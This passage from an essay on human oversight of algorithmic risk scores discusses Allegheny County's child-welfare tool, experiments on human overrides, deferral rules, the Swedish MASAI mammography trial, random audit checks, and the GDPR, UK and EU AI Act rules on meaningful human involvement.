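| Score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag, shown by mistake | 57% |

If workers had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated the same share of reports in the first two rows. They investigated twice the share when the score was too low, and they seem to have been right to. After investigators visited the families, the county opened a case for more than half of these reports, compared with 15% of the others in the same band. Among reports that should have had a mandatory flag, workers investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

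These workers did look at the scores, although ignoring them would have produced the same pattern. A later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. Among reports whose corrected scores qualified for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 65% to 77%. Among the rest, it fell from 61% to 49%. Workers had changed which families they investigated, but they did not simply follow the scores.

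The fault did not affect reports at random, which complicates the comparison. Fogliato and colleagues found that reports whose scores were too low were riskier than other reports with the same *correct* score. Workers may therefore have responded to something alarming in the call without suspecting the score. The result for the child is the same either way, but the study is better evidence that workers used other information than that they noticed errors.

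The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker and points both ways. Workers investigated 57% of mistakenly flagged cases and 66% of all flagged cases, so they resisted mistaken flags slightly more often than flags in general. But in the later analysis, they were also more likely to investigate a mistakenly flagged report than a similar report with a correct score. A mistaken flag would raise a 50% chance of investigation to about 71%. When workers investigated these reports, the county seemed less likely to find that the family needed services. Only 41 reports had a mistaken flag, and neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Both comparisons of investigation rates are consistent with workers only partly discounting mistaken flags.

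De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did as well as they did. They had heard the call, which the model did not take into account. They could still look up the correct history in the county's records. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to assess a family from the records alone. Workers hired later may not have that skill.

The screen showed only the score, not the values behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have spotted the false zeros if the screen had listed the values, but might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Workers compensated for wrong scores in individual cases, but the fault continued for more than a year. A worker who handles one call at a time can notice that a family's score looks too low, but is in a poor position to notice that the tool is losing data.

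### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Black children in Allegheny County get higher scores on average than white children. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reported a racial gap of 9 percentage points under the workers' actual decisions. It calculated that the gap would have been 20 points if the county had let the tool decide and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculation after the county supplied corrected data.

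| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The workers' gap is much smaller than the tool's, but almost the same as it was before they had a tool. They prevented an increase that would have occurred under a hypothetical policy. That policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%, which may explain part of the difference between the gaps. When Fogliato and colleagues had the tool select as many reports as the workers did, its gap was 15 points and the workers' was 9.

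Researchers disagree about whether the tool changed the gap between Black and white children compared with earlier practice. Fogliato and colleagues found no effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in a paper accepted in May 2026, found that it reduced the gap in both investigations and removals from home.

A smaller gap does not prove that the workers corrected wrong scores, because the scores of Black children may not overstate the danger they are in. Comparing the accuracy of the tool and the workers can't settle whether those scores are too high. In the original data, the tool would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% to the tool's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now say they can draw no clear conclusion about which is more accurate.

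The measure of accuracy is also doubtful. It counts an investigation as right if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again. But the decision to investigate affects both outcomes, and the workers were often trying to judge something else, such as whether the child was in immediate danger.

Even the override rate is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors declined to investigate 21.0% of the children with a mandatory flag. The rate calculated from the figures in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study is 34% of flagged cases. The two teams covered different periods and prepared the data differently, so comparing this county's override rate with another's requires knowing how each was counted.

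### What the workers said they were correcting

In July 2021 the research group behind these racial comparisons watched nine call screeners and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes four influences on how much these workers relied on the score: information the model lacked about the family, how they thought the model's abilities compared with their own, pressure from the organisation over how they used the score, and their knowledge that it predicted something different from what they had to decide.

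Cheng and colleagues note that the score takes no account of the allegation itself, so even a report of a killing would not raise it. In one of their examples, a caseworker recommended investigating a family with a score of 11 because a drug allegation, young children, a recent truancy report and untreated dental problems seemed serious together, though one or two of them would not have. In another, the score was 20, the maximum, but the caseworker saw no use in investigating the home because the child was already in custody.

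These overrides rely on information that was not available to the model, like the employer's letter at the welfare office. Other corrections are riskier. Nine of the thirteen workers said the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public services and too low if they used private ones. They may be partly wrong, since according to the county, receiving public benefits went with a *lower* score for 45% of families. If a long record does predict removal from home, a worker who discounts it makes the prediction worse, unless the removals reflect bias. Five caseworkers believed that people report Black families too readily, and they allowed for this when reading a report.

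The order of the steps may also have helped. Cheng and colleagues report that a caseworker made a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then decided with the score in view. Kawakami and colleagues instead describe the score as an input to the caseworker's recommendation, so practice may have varied. Green and Chen's participants did best when they made their own estimate before seeing a score. Workers also discussed doubtful cases across their cubicles, which gave them a chance to catch one another's mistakes.

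The interviews provide only possible explanations for how workers narrowed the racial gap. They took place three to five years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed workers statistics on the gap before asking about fairness, which could have led them to come up with explanations after the fact.

A field experiment gives firmer support for the idea that people should concentrate on what the tool leaves out. In *Better Together?* (2025), child-protection workers had access to a predictive tool for randomly selected families. When they had it, their discussions shifted towards topics that complemented its inputs, and both harm to children and racial disparities fell. The experiment tested workers and the tool together, so it does not show how workers treated faulty scores.

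### When the reviewer knows no more than the model

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports less encouraging results from an online experiment. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how US high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and a recommended answer from a statistical model or another person. The two sources' recommendations were almost identical. Some participants had to accept the recommendation, while 184 could change it.

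People who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time and made the predictions slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for those who had to accept it. People who could change the recommendation were nevertheless more confident in their answers.

Overseers in Sele and Chugunova's study were also less likely to step in when a recommendation had a large error, defined as at least 26 percentile points from the truth. A quarter of the recommendations had errors this large.

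| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of a change (percentile points) | 11.3 | 9.6 |

Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake". But the difference between 64% and 60% is small, and the participants look much like the random reviewer in the welfare example.

The study's design probably explains most of this. The model made its largest errors on students whose profiles were misleading, such as one with an unremarkable record who did brilliantly in the test. Participants saw only the same profile, so the recommendation looked reasonable to them too, and they could have spotted those errors only by luck. Allegheny's workers, by contrast, had the call and the full records. Participants also got no feedback, and the recommendation was already filled in as their answer, which made it easy to accept.

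The experiment is still a fair warning about a common arrangement, in which an official reviews suspensions from a screen that repeats the model's inputs. That official is in the same position as the students, and the power to change the result will not help. People can also pick up errors from the system. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements of defendants.

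### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues tested whether disagreement between equally good models affects real decisions. They built two models for the selective university's 2022 admissions cycle. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Their AUROCs on the most recent regular admissions round were 0.87 and 0.88. Yet they gave 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on the 1-to-10 scale, and those scores differed by about two points on average.

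For each application, chance determined which model's score the admissions officers saw, and they did not know which model it came from. No applicant got a score from a model known to be worse. Let H be the higher of an applicant's two scores and L the lower, and let Y be 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it does not. Lee and colleagues define algorithmic sensitivity as

E[ Y(H) − Y(L) ], for applicants whose two scores differ

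This measure is the average increase in an applicant's chance of admission when officers see the higher score instead of the lower one. Calculating it doesn't require judging who deserved a place, so it suits decisions that have no correct answer.

| Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference, before rounding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model scored higher (7,166) | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
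| Second model scored higher (7,139) | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| All whose scores differed (14,305) | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 |

The overall difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. The estimate was slightly negative among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

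But the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.42 percentage points runs from about −0.2 to 1.1. Lee and colleagues describe this as ruling out effects above roughly one point, which is a large change relative to the university's low admission rate. That rate was 5.44% overall and about 4% among applicants whose scores differed. A rise from 3.96% to about 5% would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. Across all 14,305 applicants, officers would admit about 150 more people if they always saw the higher score than if they always saw the lower one. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but it does not show that the choice of model is harmless to applicants.

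The small estimate may mean that the officers used the score sensibly, treating a 6 and an 8 as about the same and relying on the essays and references to decide, or that they largely ignored it. Lee and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some of their evidence somewhat supports the second reading. If officers had discounted small differences but taken the score seriously, they should have responded to large ones. There is no consistent sign that they did, although few applicants had very different scores. Lee and colleagues take the steep rise in admission rates with the score as evidence that it was a meaningful input, but the models were trained to predict this university's admissions decisions, so the rates would have risen with the score even if no officer had looked at it.

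It may have been reasonable for the officers to ignore the score. They had the same application the models used, plus recommendation letters the models didn't use. If the score added no information, the officers should have given it a likelihood ratio close to 1. The university had also introduced the score to help officers decide which files to read early or review again, not to advise them on whom to admit.

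Officers who ignore a score avoid its errors but also get no benefit from it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about oversight. It tested whether arbitrary differences between two respectable scores affected decisions, and they could have had no effect even if officers checked nothing. A third group of applications with no score would have helped to show whether officers were ignoring the scores.

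### Checks an office can run

The welfare office could repeat the Allegheny comparison on purpose. Each month it would rerun the model on corrected records, list the claims whose scores changed, and compare how often officials had overridden the recommendations on those claims and on the rest. The list alone would reveal a fault like Allegheny's within weeks, even if no official had noticed it.

This would not reveal errors caused by information missing from the records. To find those, the office has to investigate a sample of claims, and it learns most by starting with the overrides. In the example of the two reviewers, checking each reviewer's 50 overrides would show that 5 of the random reviewer's were justified, compared with 45 of the other's. Checking 200 recommendations that each reviewer accepted would find about 20 errors for the random reviewer and 12 for the other, a difference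 that could be due to chance. The office still needs to check some accepted recommendations, because an official who never overrides anything has no overrides to check.

The office could test whether the score influences officials' decisions by withholding it for a random share of claims, as the administrator in Dane County did. If officials decide just as well without it, the score doesn't explain their low error rate. If they decide much worse, they depend on the score, and the office should find out how they behave when it is wrong. It could do this safely by altering some of the scores in closed files and asking officials to decide the claims again. Officials who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the result would be an upper limit on how many wrong scores they normally catch.

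## Using the score to choose which cases a person reviews

Checks like these take up officials' time, and a welfare office with 1,000 claims may be able to investigate only 200 of them fully. It can use the score to choose which. Under deferral, software settles the cases where the model is confident and sends the others to a person. The procedure for each claim is short:

1. The model gives the claim a score R.
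2. The software calculates the model's confidence, which is the probability of the likelier outcome, or the larger of R and 1 − R.
3. If the confidence is below a set level, the claim goes to an official. Otherwise the software compares R with the cut-off and suspends or continues the payment.

With the level at 0.9, the software would settle the 700 claims scored 0.05. Officials would review the 300 claims scored 0.30 or 0.70, because these all have a confidence of only 0.70.

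*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) uses the cost of a review to derive the confidence level below which a person should review a case. Suppose a review always finds the right answer and costs a fraction c of what an error costs. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of an error, which is 1 minus the confidence, is greater than c. The level should therefore be 1 − c. For example, a level of 0.9 suits an office that would do up to ten reviews to avoid one error.

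With a fixed level, tiny changes in the scores can greatly change how many cases people have to review. In one of the paper's tests, on a language model's answers to maths problems, the highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers that passed without review fell from 73% to zero. Similarly, raising the welfare office's level from 0.70 to 0.71 increases the number of claims officials review from zero to 300.

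### Two hundred reviews

Suppose the office can carry out 200 reviews, and assume for now that officials reach the right answer in each one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the software alone would suspend the 100 claims at 0.70 and make 125 errors. If officials review the 200 claims at 0.30, they find the 60 overpaid ones, and the errors fall to 65. They would prevent just as many errors by reviewing the claims at 0.70 and half of those at 0.30, because a review in either band prevents 0.30 errors on average.

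That changes if a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed overpayment. The cut-off for suspension is then 0.8, so the software suspends nobody and all 165 overpayments continue. Reviewing a case in the higher band has a 70% chance of finding one of these overpayments, compared with 30% in the lower band.

| Officials review | Cost left, errors equally bad | Cost left, wrongful suspension four times as bad |
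|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 125 | 165 |
| All 200 claims at 0.30 | 65 | 105 |
| All 100 claims at 0.70 and 100 of those at 0.30 | 65 | 65 |

In general, a perfect review saves the expected cost of the decision that the software would otherwise make:

value of a review = the smaller of R × C_FN and (1 − R) × C_FP

Human review is most valuable when a case's score equals the cut-off. An office with a cut-off of 0.8 should therefore prioritize claims near 0.8, even though the model is less confident about claims near 0.5.

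With either set of costs, nobody opens the 700 files with a score of 0.05, and the 35 overpayments among them continue.

### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Real reviewers make mistakes, so the office also has to consider whether an official would do better than the model on a given claim. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the best rule when all errors count equally, which is to defer if

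P(the person is right about this case) > the larger of R and 1 − R

This can happen even with a perfectly calibrated score, because the person may have more information than the model. The definition of deferral in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) allows for this extra information.

Suppose an employer can confirm the claimant's hours for 100 of the 200 claims at 0.30, and officials get 10 of these wrong. For the other 100, officials have nobody to ask and get 35 wrong. The model would get 30 wrong in each group. If officials review all 200 claims, they make 45 errors. If they review only the claims with an employer to ask and the model decides the rest, there are 40 errors in total, with half the reviews. The confidence rule can't separate the two groups because all 200 claims have the same score.

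Researchers call methods that estimate such differences from data "learning to defer". *Predict Responsibly* (2017) explains that earlier methods judged the model in isolation, whereas learning to defer trains the model so that its decisions and the person's, taken together, are as good as possible. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier that predicts the outcome and a "rejector" that decides who handles the case. The classifier can then specialize in cases the person handles poorly, which should help most when data are scarce.

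The drawback is that the training data is expensive to collect, because each case needs both the person's decision and the true outcome (*Who Should Predict?*, 2023). The welfare office would have to let officials decide a set of claims in the usual way and then investigate the same claims thoroughly. It would probably have to repeat this as staff changed.

### How deferral changes the reviewer's work

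Deferral removes the easy cases from a person's workload, so it saves less time than the drop in the number of cases suggests. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested deferral in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, about 70% of which contain no animal. Their software chose the range of scores to defer that gave the highest accuracy for a limited number of reviews. It deferred about 1% of the photographs, or about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000. The researchers calculate that this would cut the work from 302 hours to 3. But the 302 hours is based on ten seconds for every photograph, and they estimate that an easy one takes one second, so a fairer starting point is about 33 hours.

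Deferred cases may also be hard for people. Volunteers who had labelled a whole collection of photographs were right about 96% of the time. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people recruited online a selection of the deferred photographs, half of which the model had got wrong. Without any message from the model, these people were right only 58.4% of the time, and on the photographs the model had got wrong, they did no better than guessing. An office that knows its officials' average accuracy therefore can't assume that they will do as well on the claims deferred to them.

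Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a hard case and concentrated more. But in a medical experiment, a similar message led to a different kind of error. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician treated three cases without AI, then six in which a model scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers had identified a set of predictions that were almost all wrong. One group of clinicians saw these predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

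| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. They may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the scores on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had, so experience may help. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase.

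Researchers often evaluate deferral by combining a model's past predictions with decisions that people made alone. Both experiments show that this can be misleading, because people decide differently when they know that a model has passed them the case.

Reviewers also need to adjust their expectations to the claims they are given. Across all 1,000 welfare claims, 16.5% are overpaid. Among the claims officials review, the rate is 30% if they review only those scored 0.30, and 50% if they review the 0.70 band and half of the 0.30 band. An official who still expects about one claim in six to be overpaid will accept claimants' explanations too readily. An official who assumes that every deferred claim is overpaid will be too suspicious, since at least half of these claimants have been paid correctly. The office can reduce both mistakes by telling officials the overpayment rate among the claims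 they are reviewing.

### Who has to wait for a review

A deferral rule can affect groups unequally without mentioning them. In the earlier example of 100 employees and 100 self-employed people, 60 employees score 0.10 and 40 score 0.60, while all the self-employed people score 0.30. If the office defers claims with a confidence below 0.8, officials review 40 employees and all 100 self-employed people. As a result, 16 employees and 70 self-employed people have to wait and answer questions despite being paid correctly.

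Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this problem under UK law, using hypothetical models for consumer loans and the risk of reoffending. In their version, a person makes every decision but doesn't always see the model's prediction. They measure its uncertainty by its entropy:

H(R) = −R log₂ R − (1 − R) log₂(1 − R)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives an outcome a probability of 0 or 1, and its maximum is 1, when R = 0.5. It falls steadily as confidence rises, so a limit on entropy selects the same cases as a limit on confidence. When entropy is above the limit, "selective abstention" hides the prediction from the person, while "selective friction" shows it with a yellow warning flag.

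Predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups that are scarce in the training data. If the model abstains on uncertain cases and a loan officer decides them instead, more members of these groups would wait longer and depend on the judgement of whichever officer handled their file. Two equally creditworthy applicants could go through different procedures because the training data included fewer people like one of them.

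Abstention can also make the model's remaining predictions less accurate for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and text datasets that abstaining could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and that accuracy in some groups fell. Suppose a model is confident about 20 of the 100 people in a group and gets 10 of them wrong, and is unsure about the other 80 and gets 24 wrong. If it abstains on those 80, its accuracy for the group falls from 66% to 50%. This can't happen if the scores are calibrated within the group, because the confident predictions would then be right more often than the others.

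Sargeant and colleagues think an abstention rule is unlikely to count as direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. Uncertainty depends on data quality and other factors, so it is not a close enough stand-in for a characteristic such as race or sex. They see a greater risk of indirect discrimination. The rule is a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone, and a claimant would have to show that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. They think being diverted into a slower and less consistent process is enough of a disadvantage. The organisation would then have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing errors.

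That defence could fail if unaided people make no fewer errors on the uncertain cases, or if a less discriminatory method would work as well. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting different limits for different groups, or using friction. Different limits seem legally awkward because a rule that treated people differently by race or sex could itself be direct discrimination, which can almost never be justified under the Act.

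They consider friction easier to defend than abstention because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer still has the information in the prediction. But they accept that it could backfire if a loan officer sees a flag on a favourable prediction and refuses the applicant out of prejudice or dislike of uncertainty. They claim that most lenders' overrides are no better than chance, but the study they cite, by Angelova and colleagues, is of bail judges. Their argument is legal, and they leave open whether friction improves decisions.

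Existing experiments offer little support for friction. The Wisconsin court's written warnings about COMPAS, a similar measure, did not improve people's predictions. In the Serengeti study, people who saw both the deferral message and the model's prediction were right about 59% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those who saw only the message. But these photographs were a hard test, because the model was right about only half of them. A calibrated welfare score is much more informative. If officials receive all 300 uncertain claims without scores, they know only that about 43% are overpaid. With the scores, they can separate 200 claims with a 30% risk from 100 with a 70% risk. I would show the score to officials who know what it means, and measure whether they override it more often for some groups.

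### Mammograms in Sweden

Breast screening provides the best evidence that a risk score can direct human attention well. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether a score could identify mammograms that needed only one reader (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara.

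Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could work as single readers. The score is a ranking, not a probability. Transpara's makers had set the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10 in the trial. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas after reading the images without them.

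| | AI score sets the number of readers | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI-supported procedure reduced readings by 44.2% and detected 29% more cancers. Higher detection alone does not show that using a single reader is safe, since radiologists may still have missed dangerous cancers in low-scoring cases. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last one.

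*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This makes an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, unlikely, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

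The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Using fewer readers explains the time saved but is unlikely to find more cancers by itself. The extra detections probably came from the marks and from radiologists knowing the score. Hernström and colleagues wanted this knowledge to make radiologists more reluctant to recall women with low scores and less likely to overlook a cancer in women with high ones. Radiologists were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

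Screening is an unusually favourable setting for this use of scores. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the score never settled a case alone, and most of the readers examined more than 5,000 mammograms a year. A false alarm led to more tests, which are distressing but quickly correct the error, whereas a claimant whose payments are suspended may lose rent money. Most importantly, doctors usually diagnose missed cancers later, and a registry records them whatever the score was, so the researchers could count the errors among women who had not been recalled. An overpaid claim may never be discovered if no official checks it.

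### Errors that the model is confident about

Even in screening, many undetected cancers are in the low-scoring group. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied Transpara to past examinations. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Not all of these low scores are mistakes, since a cancer may have grown after the mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs.

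In MASAI, a human reader could still catch a cancer with a low score, but under full deferral nobody would review the low-scoring cases. If the welfare office's scores are calibrated, it at least knows that about 5% of the 700 claims at 0.05 are overpaid. But if a database fault deleted signs of risk, as in Allegheny County, and the true rate among these claims rose to 20%, the office would miss 140 overpayments instead of 35. Its officials wouldn't notice, because they never see these claims.

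The remedy is to check some confident cases at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides cases into bands by confidence, has people check a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the band:

estimated accuracy = Σ (N_j / N) × (share of checked cases in band j that the model got right)

Here N_j is the number of cases in band j and N is the total. The estimate is valid even if the model's confidence is badly miscalibrated, because the confidence is used only to sort cases into bands, and the cases to check are chosen at random from each band.

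Suppose the welfare office uses 50 of its 200 reviews to check random claims from the lowest band. If the rate there is still 5%, officials will find two or three overpayments on average. If they treat seven or more as a warning, they will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time and detect a rise to 20% about 90% of the time. One sample would reveal a rise to 10% less than a quarter of the time, so the office would need to combine several months' results to detect it reliably.

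With equal costs, these 50 checks in the lowest band prevent only 2.5 errors, while the same number of reviews in the 0.30 band would have prevented 15. The office gives up about 12 corrections to find out whether it can trust the scores of 700 claims that nobody would otherwise review. That seems worthwhile, especially after a change to the forms, the benefit rules or the database. A manager who judges reviewers by how many overpayments they find will be tempted to drop the checks, because most of them find nothing.

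Random checks measure how common confident errors are but find few of them. To find more, an office could compare two models that use different records and review the cases where they disagree. *The record is part of the task* (2026) tested this on aviation safety reports, using one model that read the full narrative and another that read a short synopsis. Reviewing the reports where the two disagreed caught more of the synopsis model's errors than reviewing the reports where it was least confident. This held for every review budget from 1% to 30% of the reports.

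The office can also check some claims more often than others. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) proposes using an AI system's predictions to choose which of a company's transactions to sample in an audit. The auditor can stop sooner if the predictions are accurate, and the method is designed to do about as well as the best one without AI if they are poor. The welfare office could similarly check large payments more often, provided that it records each claim's chance of selection and corrects for it in the estimate. The estimate would still not cover claims that had no chance of selection.

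## What the law and the workplace must provide

An office may skip random checks and careful reviews unless somebody insists on them. European law has long restricted decisions made without a human, and newer rules describe what the human must be able to do. The employer mostly determines whether an official can do this on an ordinary working day.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as a risk score does. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly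 consented.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited how far organisations can avoid the rule by having software produce only a score and a person make the decision. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the estimates to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

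The CJEU disagreed. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on borrowers was significant, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Producing a probability is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, borrowers would be unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally would not have the information.

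Passing a score to a human does not by itself take a decision outside Article 22. If the welfare office buys its scores from a company, and its officials suspend 97 of the 100 claims scored 0.70, the company is probably making automated decisions, even though an official signs every suspension.

The judgment is a less certain guide if the office calculates the scores itself. The Court relied partly on the gap in protection between two separate organisations, which doesn't arise when one office both scores and decides. That office could still break the rule if its officials only sign the software's proposals. The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much, and agreement rates alone can't show whether an office has relied too much on the scores.

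Under the judgment, a national law that authorises automated decisions must also require "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", along with measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A lender would struggle to defend a badly miscalibrated score as appropriate, but the Court did not specify a calibration test.

Where the GDPR allows an automated decision, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene. That human is then the safeguard, and needs as much time, information and authority as someone involved in the decision from the start.

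### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Organisations may now make most of their significant decisions automatically, provided that they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain more restricted.

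Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The more an official's decision rests on a risk score, the harder it is for the office to argue that a human was meaningfully involved. The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement and which do not.

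The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if the process includes an *opportunity* for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody ever uses it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. In one example from its chapter *What is ADM*, an insurer turns information about a person's driving into a risk score. The score is profiling, and using it to set the premium without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, lists some of the draft's criteria for human review. The reviewer must take an active part and should have the training to understand the system's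 logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designers finish their work before any real decision arises.

The final guidance does not seem to have appeared yet. The ICO's *Technology* page gave its publication date as "Winter 2026". A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS (2026), the responsible government department. On 13 November, the Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. British organisations have had the new law since February, but only a draft of the regulator's detailed advice.

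They may also overestimate how much oversight they have. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. When the ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers, many called their tools "decision support", but Inside Privacy reports that the evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. The two groups of organisations differ, so these findings don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a regulator should look at what reviewers do before accepting an employer's description of it.

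### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many decisions about public benefits, credit and recruitment. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The second column applies them to the welfare office.

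| The overseer must be able to | For a welfare score, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Knowing that the model has seen few claims of this kind, or noticing that risky claims have started to score 0.05 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that people tend to accept a score without enough checking |
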